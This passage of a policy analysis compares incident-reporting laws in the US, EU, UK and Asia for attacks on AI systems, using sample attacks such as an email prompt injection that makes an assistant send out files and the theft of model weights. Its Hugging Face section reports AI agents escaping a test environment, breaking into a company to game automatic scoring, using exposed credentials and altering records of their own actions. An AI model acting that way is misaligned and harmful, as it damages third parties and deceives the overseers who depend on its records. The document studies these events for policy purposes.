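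Federal agencies have the strictest deadline. A civilian agency must report to CISA within an hour after its security staff identify a possible compromise of a federal system, and it must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days. The White House budget office publishes yearly incident totals. Pentagon contractors have 72 hours to report an incident that affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it, while reporting terms in civilian agency contracts vary. An AI developer with a defence contract would not necessarily have to report a theft from a research network that holds no defence information.

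### The sample attacks under each law

The answers below assume that CISA's final rule resembles its 2024 proposal.

| Sample attack | State frontier laws | CIRCIA, once in force | SEC rule | State breach laws | Federal agencies and defence contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email case: hidden instructions make an assistant send out internal files | No | Yes, if the employer is covered and the loss is substantial | Only if the employer is publicly traded and the loss is material | Yes, if the files contain protected personal data | Agency: yes. Contractor: if defence information is involved |
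| Stolen-weights case: an intruder copies an unreleased model and no visible harm follows | No, until death or injury follows | Probably, if the developer is covered | Probably, if the developer is publicly traded | No | Contractor: only if the intrusion affects defence information or systems that hold it |
| Poisoned-package case: tampered code in a shared library steals passwords and keys | No | Yes, for covered companies with a substantial intrusion | Only for publicly traded companies with a material loss | Sometimes: passwords to people's online accounts can count | Agency: yes. Contractor: if defence systems ran the code |
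| Copying case: thousands of accounts query a model to clone it | No | Probably not: nobody broke in | Doubtful, even if the loss is material | No | Probably not |

The state frontier laws, the only ones in the table written for AI developers, do not require a report of any of the four attacks as described. Under the other laws, the duty to report depends more on who the victim is than on what the attacker did. For example, a hospital, a listed retailer and a small private law firm hit by the email attack could have three different sets of duties.

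In the poisoned-package case, the duty to report would usually fall on the companies that installed the package. The maintainer and the non-profit repository are probably too small for CIRCIA to cover, and they have no shareholders to inform. Yet they are the first to know which versions are bad, so the law would not require the most useful warning.

The largest gap is in the stolen-weights case. As of December 2026, if a thief stole the weights of a developer's best model, none of these laws would require the developer to report the theft to any authority if it had no publicly traded securities, the thief took no personal data or defence information, and nobody was hurt.

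### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting duty.

The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. When Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model had driven the agents. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected "as required".

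OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible, which it disclosed publicly the next day. It later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

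More details followed over the next five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and it promised to notify the service owners directly. Hugging Face published a technical account the next day. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations it had asked to investigate. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report still left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

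The duty to report could not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner, because the company did not know it had anything to report. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to California, from about 20 July to 4 August, and 72 hours to report it to New York, ending on 23 July. OpenAI announced the breach before both deadlines. A report to California would also have been confidential and could have been much shorter than what OpenAI published voluntarily.

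### Why no state law clearly required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the breach against the definition shared by the three states. They wrote in July, when only California's law was in force. The kinds of incident that depend on death, injury or catastrophic harm plainly did not apply, which left the clause about a model deceiving its developer. They split that clause into three conditions and found each of them open to argument:

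1. **Deception against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **Behaviour outside a test designed to elicit it.** The agents were in a test at the time, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met.
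3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, and nearly any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible harm to some extent.

Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce answers to the test before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Some agents altered records of their own actions. This behavior looks much more like deception than a single-minded search for answers does. A lawyer could still object that trying to fool a scoring program is different from subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring".

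The third condition may also be easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena suggest. Unlike the others, it requires evidence of increased risk rather than harm. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control, and the agents' breach involved both. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and took it as a sign that hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. This doesn't prove that a future attack could cause a billion dollars of damage, but it supports a reasonable argument that the breach was reportable.

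California's government took the opposite view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Snow's office receives the reports, so developers will probably take his statement as guidance. But he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings about altered records, and his statement does not bind a court. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and that those did not trigger the law either.

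State officials responded in other ways. On 4 September, three lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He then sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

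The subpoena and the lawsuit show that a state can pursue a company over an incident that its reporting law does not clearly cover. But Bonta could act because the incident was already public. If OpenAI had kept quiet after tracing the attack to its own agents, Hugging Face might have gone on looking for an unknown intruder.

### For and against narrow triggers

Legislators deliberately kept SB 53 narrow. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have regulated frontier developers much more heavily. In a synopsis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. In the law's findings, the legislature calls for alerting the government to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A reporting trigger that requires death or injury serves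 that aim, since few companies will ever have to file a report and officials can concentrate on disasters.

Caution also makes sense while the technology is changing fast. Singer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. The law's supporters can add that a death or injury is easier to recognise than an increased risk.

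A law meant to gather evidence will gather little if the reports arrive only after people have been hurt. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government will already know about an incident that kills dozens of people. They also object that a company must establish deception or increased risk before it has to report, even though the reports are meant to give officials the information to judge such things. They think companies should have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm follows. Singer and colleagues, who view the law much more favourably, also want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

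The report is short, which weakens the concern about burden. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty can cover many more events, and that lawmakers could save the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Besides filling out the form, a company pays lawyers to decide whether an event qualifies, and a report may lead to an investigation. Those costs would be considerable for a vague category such as deception, but lower for stolen weights, because a developer that has confirmed the theft of its model does not need a long legal analysis to know what happened. Such thefts are also presumably rare enough that requiring reports of them would not overwhelm anyone.

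Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the original bill. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The request makes it harder to argue that the largest developers could not cope with a broader duty. It does not prove that such a duty would be cheap for everyone, because OpenAI had just been through an embarrassing breach and can afford compliance more easily than a smaller rival.

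## Duties to report in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asia

If attackers steal the weights of a Californian developer's best model, the developer may have to tell the European Commission within five days, even if no American law requires it to tell anyone. The deadline comes from an EU code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed. India lists attacks on AI systems among the events that organisations must report, and gives them six hours to do so. Elsewhere in Europe and Asia, legislators mostly wrote the rules for ordinary cyber incidents, so an attack on an AI system must be reported only if the victim or the damage falls within those rules.

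### The EU's duty on the largest models

One of the AI Act's two reporting duties applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these companies to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the EU AI Office "without undue delay".

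The Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, makes an incident or malfunction of an AI system "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

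The stolen-weights case does not fit this definition well. Nobody is hurt, and the developer can still use its model as before. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns a different duty but interprets the same words, treats harm to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The definition also covers AI *systems*, while Article 55 concerns *models*. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch and refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

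The Code fills much of the gap. It sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms in the Act. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, a category the Act lacks. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm group act legal, a developer has five days to report such a breach, including the theft of model weights, even without evidence that it harmed anyone.

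The reports are also much more detailed than California's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause among the required details. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal, a company that lacks some facts at first can note that they are missing. This makes a five-day deadline realistic for a theft of model weights, since a developer may confirm the theft long before it learns how the intruder got in.

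The stolen model in this case is unreleased, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. A developer's lawyer could therefore argue that Article 55 does not cover the theft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supports a broader reading, because it expects developers to assess systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle". A signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, but a company outside the Code might try it. If that argument succeeded, the result would be bad, because a developer's most valuable model is often one it has not released.

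The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting commitment. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign still have the duty in Article 55, but must convince the Commission that they comply in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, far above the maximum in Illinois.

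The break-in at Hugging Face arguably came under the five-day deadline too, because the Code's category of serious breaches includes cyberattacks. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026, so it would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office.

Any such report would be confidential. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish reports or count them, and the office does not appear to have released any figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has reported a theft under the Code.

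### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

The Act's other reporting duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where it happened. The provider usually has 15 days, but 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or harms people's collective interests in several countries.

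These deadlines have little effect yet. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but a few days earlier the EU had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. On the most natural reading, nobody can owe a report under Article 73 until those rules apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. Systems already on sale by those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool that a private company sells unchanged from 2026 onwards might never be covered. However, providers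 of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, as will providers of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This should make patterns easier to spot, since one office will receive reports that would otherwise be spread across up to 27 national authorities. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country.

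It is less clear how well Article 73 will capture attacks. The Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents, but none of its examples involves an attacker. The guidance also limits the duty to harm that arises during intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Harm from an attack should usually count even if a company argues that the attack was unforeseeable, because Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which shows that legislators foresaw such attacks.

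The overlap with other laws is a bigger problem. AI that helps run water, gas, electricity or road traffic is classed as high-risk, but companies in these sectors already report cyber incidents under older laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an attacker manipulated the AI that balances a power grid and caused a blackout, the operator would inform its cybersecurity authority, but the authority responsible for AI might not be told. This avoids duplicate paperwork but splits the evidence about attacks on AI between agencies, unless the cybersecurity form includes a question about whether AI was involved and somebody passes on the answer.

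The requirement of irreversibility excludes more cases. The Commission's examples include destroyed equipment and records that nobody can reconstruct. An attack that shut down an AI system for a weekend would not qualify if the operator could simply restart it.

Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities about a serious incident before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. A security team under attack will want to change the system immediately, but the rule need not delay it long, because the provider can file an incomplete first report. The rule helps preserve evidence, which many AI companies neglect to do. The Commission should still say explicitly that cutting off an attacker comes first.

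The European Commission's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents was due in August 2025. The Commission released a draft that September and asked for comments on overlaps with other reporting laws, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

### Exploited flaws and significant incidents

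Two European cybersecurity laws will probably produce more reports about attacks on AI than the AI Act does, at least until 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from smart locks to office software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that an attacker is actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. They submit these reports through a platform that ENISA runs, and must also inform affected users. Of the laws discussed here, this one most directly links reporting to the government with warning potential victims.

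EchoLeak would not have triggered this duty, because there was no evidence of an attack. The email case would trigger it if the assistant is part of a product such as office software and its supplier learns what happened. A chatbot that people reach only through a website is probably a service, which the Act leaves to other laws. If the supplier never finds a remedy for a prompt injection flaw, the 14-day period for the final notice never begins, and the authorities may receive only the first two notices.

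In the poisoned-package case, a company whose product ran the tampered code would have to report a severe incident. An unpaid maintainer who does not sell the package would not have to, and foundations that support free software have only limited duties. As under American law, the people most likely to discover the bad versions are often exempt.

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. They must give an early warning of a "significant" incident within 24 hours, submit a notification within 72 hours and send a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. This matters for AI because organisations must report incidents that could cause such harm,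 even if none has occurred yet.

For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, a 2024 regulation defines a "significant" incident. An incident qualifies if, for example, it has led or could lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets. Unreleased weights are almost certainly a trade secret if the developer has tried to protect them. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Google would therefore have 24 hours to send a warning if its weights were stolen, whatever the thief did next. But NIS2 does not list AI development as a sector. A company that only trains models would have to report only if it also counted as, say, a cloud provider, and lawyers could argue about whether selling access to a model makes it one.

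European data protection law fills some of the remaining gaps. A company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law protects any information about an identifiable person, a much broader category than the lists of data in American state laws cover. In the email case, the stolen internal files would nearly always contain personal data. Even model weights might, because Europe's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

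A European hospital could have to report a single attack on its AI assistant under several laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of a wider Digital Omnibus. Those changes were still under negotiation when the separate amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

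Published figures are scarce here too. National authorities send ENISA anonymised summaries under NIS2 every three months, but the directive does not require the summaries to list attacks on AI separately. ENISA must prepare a report every two years on trends in the Cyber Resilience Act notifications, and the first is not due until September 2028.

### The United Kingdom

No British law requires a company to report an attack because the target was an AI system. The main cybersecurity rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, apply to essential services and to some digital businesses, including cloud providers. These companies have 72 hours to report an incident, but whether they must report it depends mainly on how seriously it affected the service. Copying a model while the service keeps running would normally fall below that threshold.

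The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. The bill would extend these rules to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Organisations would have to send their regulator and the NCSC a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. They would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not. The government planned to bring most of these duties into force through later regulations.

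The bill as introduced has no category for AI developers. It could cover a developer that runs its own large data centre or sells cloud services. A developer that rents its computers could have its model weights stolen without having to report anything, although the data centre's owner might have a duty to report if the intruder got in through the data centre.

Britain's AI-specific rules are voluntary. In January 2025 the government published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, which asks developers and operators to plan for incidents and to help users affected by them. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

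The NCSC takes voluntary reports from any organisation and publishes yearly totals. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, of which 204 were nationally significant, but the totals did not separate attacks on AI. The AI Security Institute knows far more about models because developers voluntarily give it access for testing, but it has no legal power to make them report a theft. It would learn that a model's weights had been stolen only if the developer or another part of government chose to tell it.

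The email case is simpler because British data protection law kept the European 72-hour rule. An employer whose AI assistant leaked personal data would usually report the leak to the data protection regulator. The regulator publishes counts of such breaches by type, using categories it devised for conventional attacks, such as phishing and ransomware.

### India's six-hour rule

In April 2022, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued directions requiring organisations to report 20 types of incident. The list, which predates ChatGPT, includes attacks or "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting systems, servers, software or applications related to AI and machine learning. Organisations must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told of it. The duty covers companies, data centres, online services and government bodies, and failure to comply can lead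 to a fine or up to a year in prison.

Under this wording, both the stolen-weights case and the email case are reportable, even without death, injury or financial loss. "Suspicious activities" might also include the copying case, which hardly any other law covers. Thousands of fraudulent accounts querying a model in the same narrow way are suspicious, whether or not one calls it an attack.

CERT-In later narrowed the duty in its answers to frequently asked questions. The answers focus the six-hour deadline on serious incidents, such as severe intrusions, data leaks and threats to human safety, and let organisations supply further details later. They do not have the force of law, but they make the rule more practical, since a literal reading would require companies to report every odd prompt sent to a chatbot. The answers also extend the duty to foreign companies that serve users in India,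 so an American developer may have to report there.

India shows that a government can name attacks on AI in a reporting law without first agreeing on a detailed taxonomy. The rule's effect is much harder to judge. CERT-In counted more than two million cyber incidents of all kinds in 2024 but does not appear to publish how many fell into the AI category. Since the agency already has the category, publishing the yearly count would take almost no work. The number might be disappointingly small, because six hours after an intrusion few companies know whether the target was a model or just the server it was on.

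### China's graded duties

New rules from China's internet regulator on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades, and companies must report the three most serious. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. Most other companies that run networks or online services in China have four hours to inform the regulator's provincial office. All of them must submit a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

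The grades depend on damage. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct economic loss of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). Training a leading model costs far more than that, but the developer still has its copy, so it is debatable whether the theft caused a *direct* loss. The theft could also qualify if officials regard the weights as important data. The email case would usually not qualify unless the assistant had access to a very large customer database.

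China's 2023 rules on generative AI also impose a duty that mainly concerns misuse. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users who exploit the service for illegal activities. A company must therefore report a jailbreak that produces banned political content under these rules, while theft of the model itself comes under the general rules.

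Since 2021, companies that supply network products in China have also had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited them. The government would therefore learn of a flaw like EchoLeak in a Chinese product long before the public did. The same rules forbid people to share details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier, which limits what China's researchers can tell foreign governments. The regulators do not appear to publish figures on attacks against AI under any of these rules.

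### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

South Korea has the broadest duty of the three. Companies that provide online services must report a hacking incident to the authorities within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not it caused serious harm. A Korean developer that found an intruder had copied its weights would have to report the intrusion. The email case probably qualifies too if the employer runs an online service. However, the law describes attacks on networks and systems, and a lawyer might question whether a misleading email to an assistant counts as such an attack.

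South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but the reporting duty still comes from the older law. The government publishes counts of reports under that law, which totaled 1,887 in 2024, and groups them into categories such as server hacking and malware. A theft of model weights would most likely be counted as server hacking.

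Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on cooperation. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but the law sets no deadline for reporting an attack. A separate 2025 law on cyber defence requires operators of core infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, to report cyber incidents. That requirement was due to take effect by November 2026. Companies must also report serious leaks of personal data, normally with a first notice within three to five days. A Japanese AI developer outside the core infrastructure sectors could therefore have its model weights stolen and not be required to report it, but it would have to report a leak of enough customer records by an AI assistant.

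Singapore requires owners of computer systems that the government has designated as critical infrastructure to report incidents within two hours, one of the shortest deadlines anywhere. Other companies have three days to report a breach of personal data that affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. Singapore's cybersecurity agency also has voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems.

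### Two attacks under each country's rules

The table assumes that the victim operates in the country concerned, and "personal data" refers to the separate data protection law there.

| Rule | First deadline | Stolen-weights case | Email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious breach | Yes for signatories, though the model is unreleased | Possibly, if the breach is serious and the developer learns of it |
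| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, in practice from December 2027 | No | No: an office assistant is not normally high-risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Probably not, unless the intruder also endangered a product | Yes, for the supplier of a covered product |
| EU NIS2 directive | 24 hours | Yes, for a cloud company | Yes, if the employer is covered and the damage considerable |
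| UK rules of 2018 | 72 hours | Probably not | Usually only if personal data leaked |
| India | 6 hours | Yes | Yes |
| China | 1 to 4 hours | Depends on the loss and the status of the data | Only for a very large leak or loss |
| Japan | Varies | No, outside core infrastructure | Only for core infrastructure or personal data |
| South Korea | 24 hours | Yes, for an online service provider | Probably, for an online service provider |
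| Singapore | 2 hours for critical infrastructure | No, outside critical infrastructure | Only for critical infrastructure or personal data |

A developer that sells a model worldwide could face several of these deadlines at once. If the model is stolen, the developer might owe India a notice within hours, a Korean agency one within a day and the AI Office one within a week. The forms differ, and so do the facts that make the theft reportable. The governments that receive these notices may not learn that others have the same information.

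### Sharing reports across borders

On paper, the EU has fairly good rules for sharing reports internally. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents under Article 73, and ENISA's platform can pass a warning about an exploited product to every EU country where people use the product.

The EU can also share reports with other countries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to set up such an exchange. They expect the AI Office to receive information that matters for American public safety, and consider the cost small compared with the benefit. The companies will already have written the reports.

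They have a good case, particularly for stolen weights. Today, the AI Office could know that somebody had stolen an American company's best model while CISA did not. American investigators would be much better placed than European ones to examine the developer's network and pursue the thief.

However, Article 78 may be an obstacle because it refers to "regulatory authorities". CAISI, the American body that evaluates advanced models, is not a regulator, and neither is the UK's AI Security Institute. On a strict reading, the AI Office could share a report with an agency that regulates companies but not with the specialists best able to understand it. To address this, a confidentiality agreement could name an eligible agency and allow it to consult those specialists.

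Companies might also write more cautious reports if they expect foreign governments to read them. A developer may trust the AI Office with the details of its defences but worry that they will leak if more agencies receive them. A shorter version of the report would be enough for most purposes. To warn other developers about a theft, an agency needs to know how the intruder got in and what to look for, and can usually leave out the victim's name and the design of the model.

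## How much goes unreported

Nobody knows what fraction of attacks on AI systems is reported to governments. An attack normally enters the public record after somebody detects it, recognises it as an attack on AI and reports it, and the victim or an authority then publishes it. There is some evidence on each of these four steps, though much of it comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

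### Where attacks drop out

Attacks are hard to detect when the system keeps working. In the stolen-weights case the developer still has its model, and in the email case the assistant may give the employee a good answer while it sends files elsewhere. A company that becomes suspicious later needs old logs. EU law requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this may be too short when an attack on an AI agent builds up in small steps. Among organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, 97% had no access controls for AI, according to IBM (2025). Companies without these controls probably also have poor records of who used their models.

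A company can also notice the damage but misclassify it. If a thief uses a stolen password to copy a model, the security team may record it as phishing. A poisoned model can look like a badly trained one. According to the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, the organisation's common reporting framework lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity, so an authority that relies on it may struggle to separate attacks from accidents.

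Attacks go unreported when victims have no duty to report them, or fear the consequences of reporting more than the penalty for silence. The public may not learn about reported attacks either, because most authorities keep reports confidential or release totals that do not separate attacks on AI from other incidents.

Outsiders can sometimes discover unreported attacks by examining tampered code or talking to a victim's employees, but they have little chance of spotting one that happened entirely inside one company's network.

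### A worked example

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks on AI systems in a year. The percentages in this table are invented, and each applies only to the attacks remaining after the previous step.

| Step | Share that gets through | Attacks left | Attacks made public if this step alone worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 40% | 400 | About 38 |
| Recognised as an attack on AI | 50% | 200 | 30 |
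| Reported to an authority | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Published | 25% | 15 | 60 |

The public sees 15 of the 1,000 attacks, because 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Since the shares multiply, the step with the lowest share has the most room for improvement. That step is publication, and raising its share to 100% would quadruple the number of public cases. Smaller improvements also help most there. Adding ten percentage points to publication would bring the public total to 21, while adding ten to recognition would bring it to 18.

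However, publication does not change what the authorities know. In this example, they hear of 60 attacks, and they would hear of 200 if victims reported every attack they recognized. They would still not know about the other 800, because the victims either did not detect those attacks or mistook them for something else.

A count of public cases cannot give a useful estimate of total attacks, because nobody knows the real percentages to within ten points. With 15 public cases and these percentages, the estimate is 1,000 attacks. If every percentage were ten points higher, the estimate would be about 360, and if every one were ten points lower, it would be about 4,200.

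Some attacks are also more likely to become public than others, which the example leaves out. Victims probably detect clumsy attacks more often than skilful ones, and are least willing to report the embarrassing ones. The 15 public cases would then be a poor sample of the 1,000, so a security team that studied only those cases would prepare for the wrong attackers.

### Asking companies whether they were attacked

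Surveys avoid part of the reporting problem, because a company may disclose in an anonymous questionnaire what it would not tell a regulator. But their results differ enormously. Academics ran one of the six surveys compared here, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). The other five come from companies. IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsored two, one from 2025 and its successor, IBM (2026). The others come from HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models; IO, which sells compliance software and whose survey is described in *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* (Mitchell, 2025); and Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice.

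| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people who work with machine learning | 3.6% described an attack on machine learning |
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT leaders | 74% definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024 |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 13% had a breach of AI models or applications, and 8% did not know |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders, March to May 2025 | 29% had an attack on the infrastructure of generative AI applications, and 32% had a prompt-based attack on AI applications |
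| Mitchell, on IO's survey | 3,001 security managers in the UK and US | 26% had suffered data poisoning in the past year |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | More than 20% had a breach targeting AI models or applications |

Grosse and colleagues got a low figure partly because they asked people to describe what had happened. Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system. Nine of them gave no usable details, six described data breaches with no clear link to machine learning, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Two of the remaining five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one of the clearest cases, which was closer to a labour dispute, workers who labelled training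 data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

This survey's sample does not represent the industry, because the researchers recruited unpaid volunteers, largely through their own contacts and online communities. Fewer than a third of participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and the others may have missed some. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the spread of assistants that read emails from strangers. Its 3.6% is therefore a poor guide to 2026. Still, its positive answers fell from 24 to five on closer questioning, which is a good reason to distrust any survey that reports only how many people said yes. If HiddenLayer's 74% shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 15%.

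The Ponemon Institute, which did IBM's research, studied only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, so the 13% is not a share of all companies. It amounts to about 78 organisations and excludes any company whose only attack went undetected. The rise to more than 20% a year later may reflect more attacks, more use of AI, or more companies checking. The most common causes in 2026 were weaknesses around the model, namely compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's headline finding that year, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", concerns attackers who used AI, not attacks on AI systems.

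The IO figure is the hardest to believe. For it to be accurate, a quarter of companies would have had to detect tampering with training data. Such tampering is difficult even for specialists to detect, and many companies do not train models at all. Some respondents may have counted any bad data that got into an AI product.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly gathered ones, for a total of 32 incidents. The researchers gathered their own cases because published accounts usually leave out crucial facts about the company and its AI application, which makes the attacker's motives hard to study. Many of the 32 incidents happened because someone had neglected ordinary security or privacy practices. Like the public databases, the collection can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

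### Asking companies whether they kept quiet

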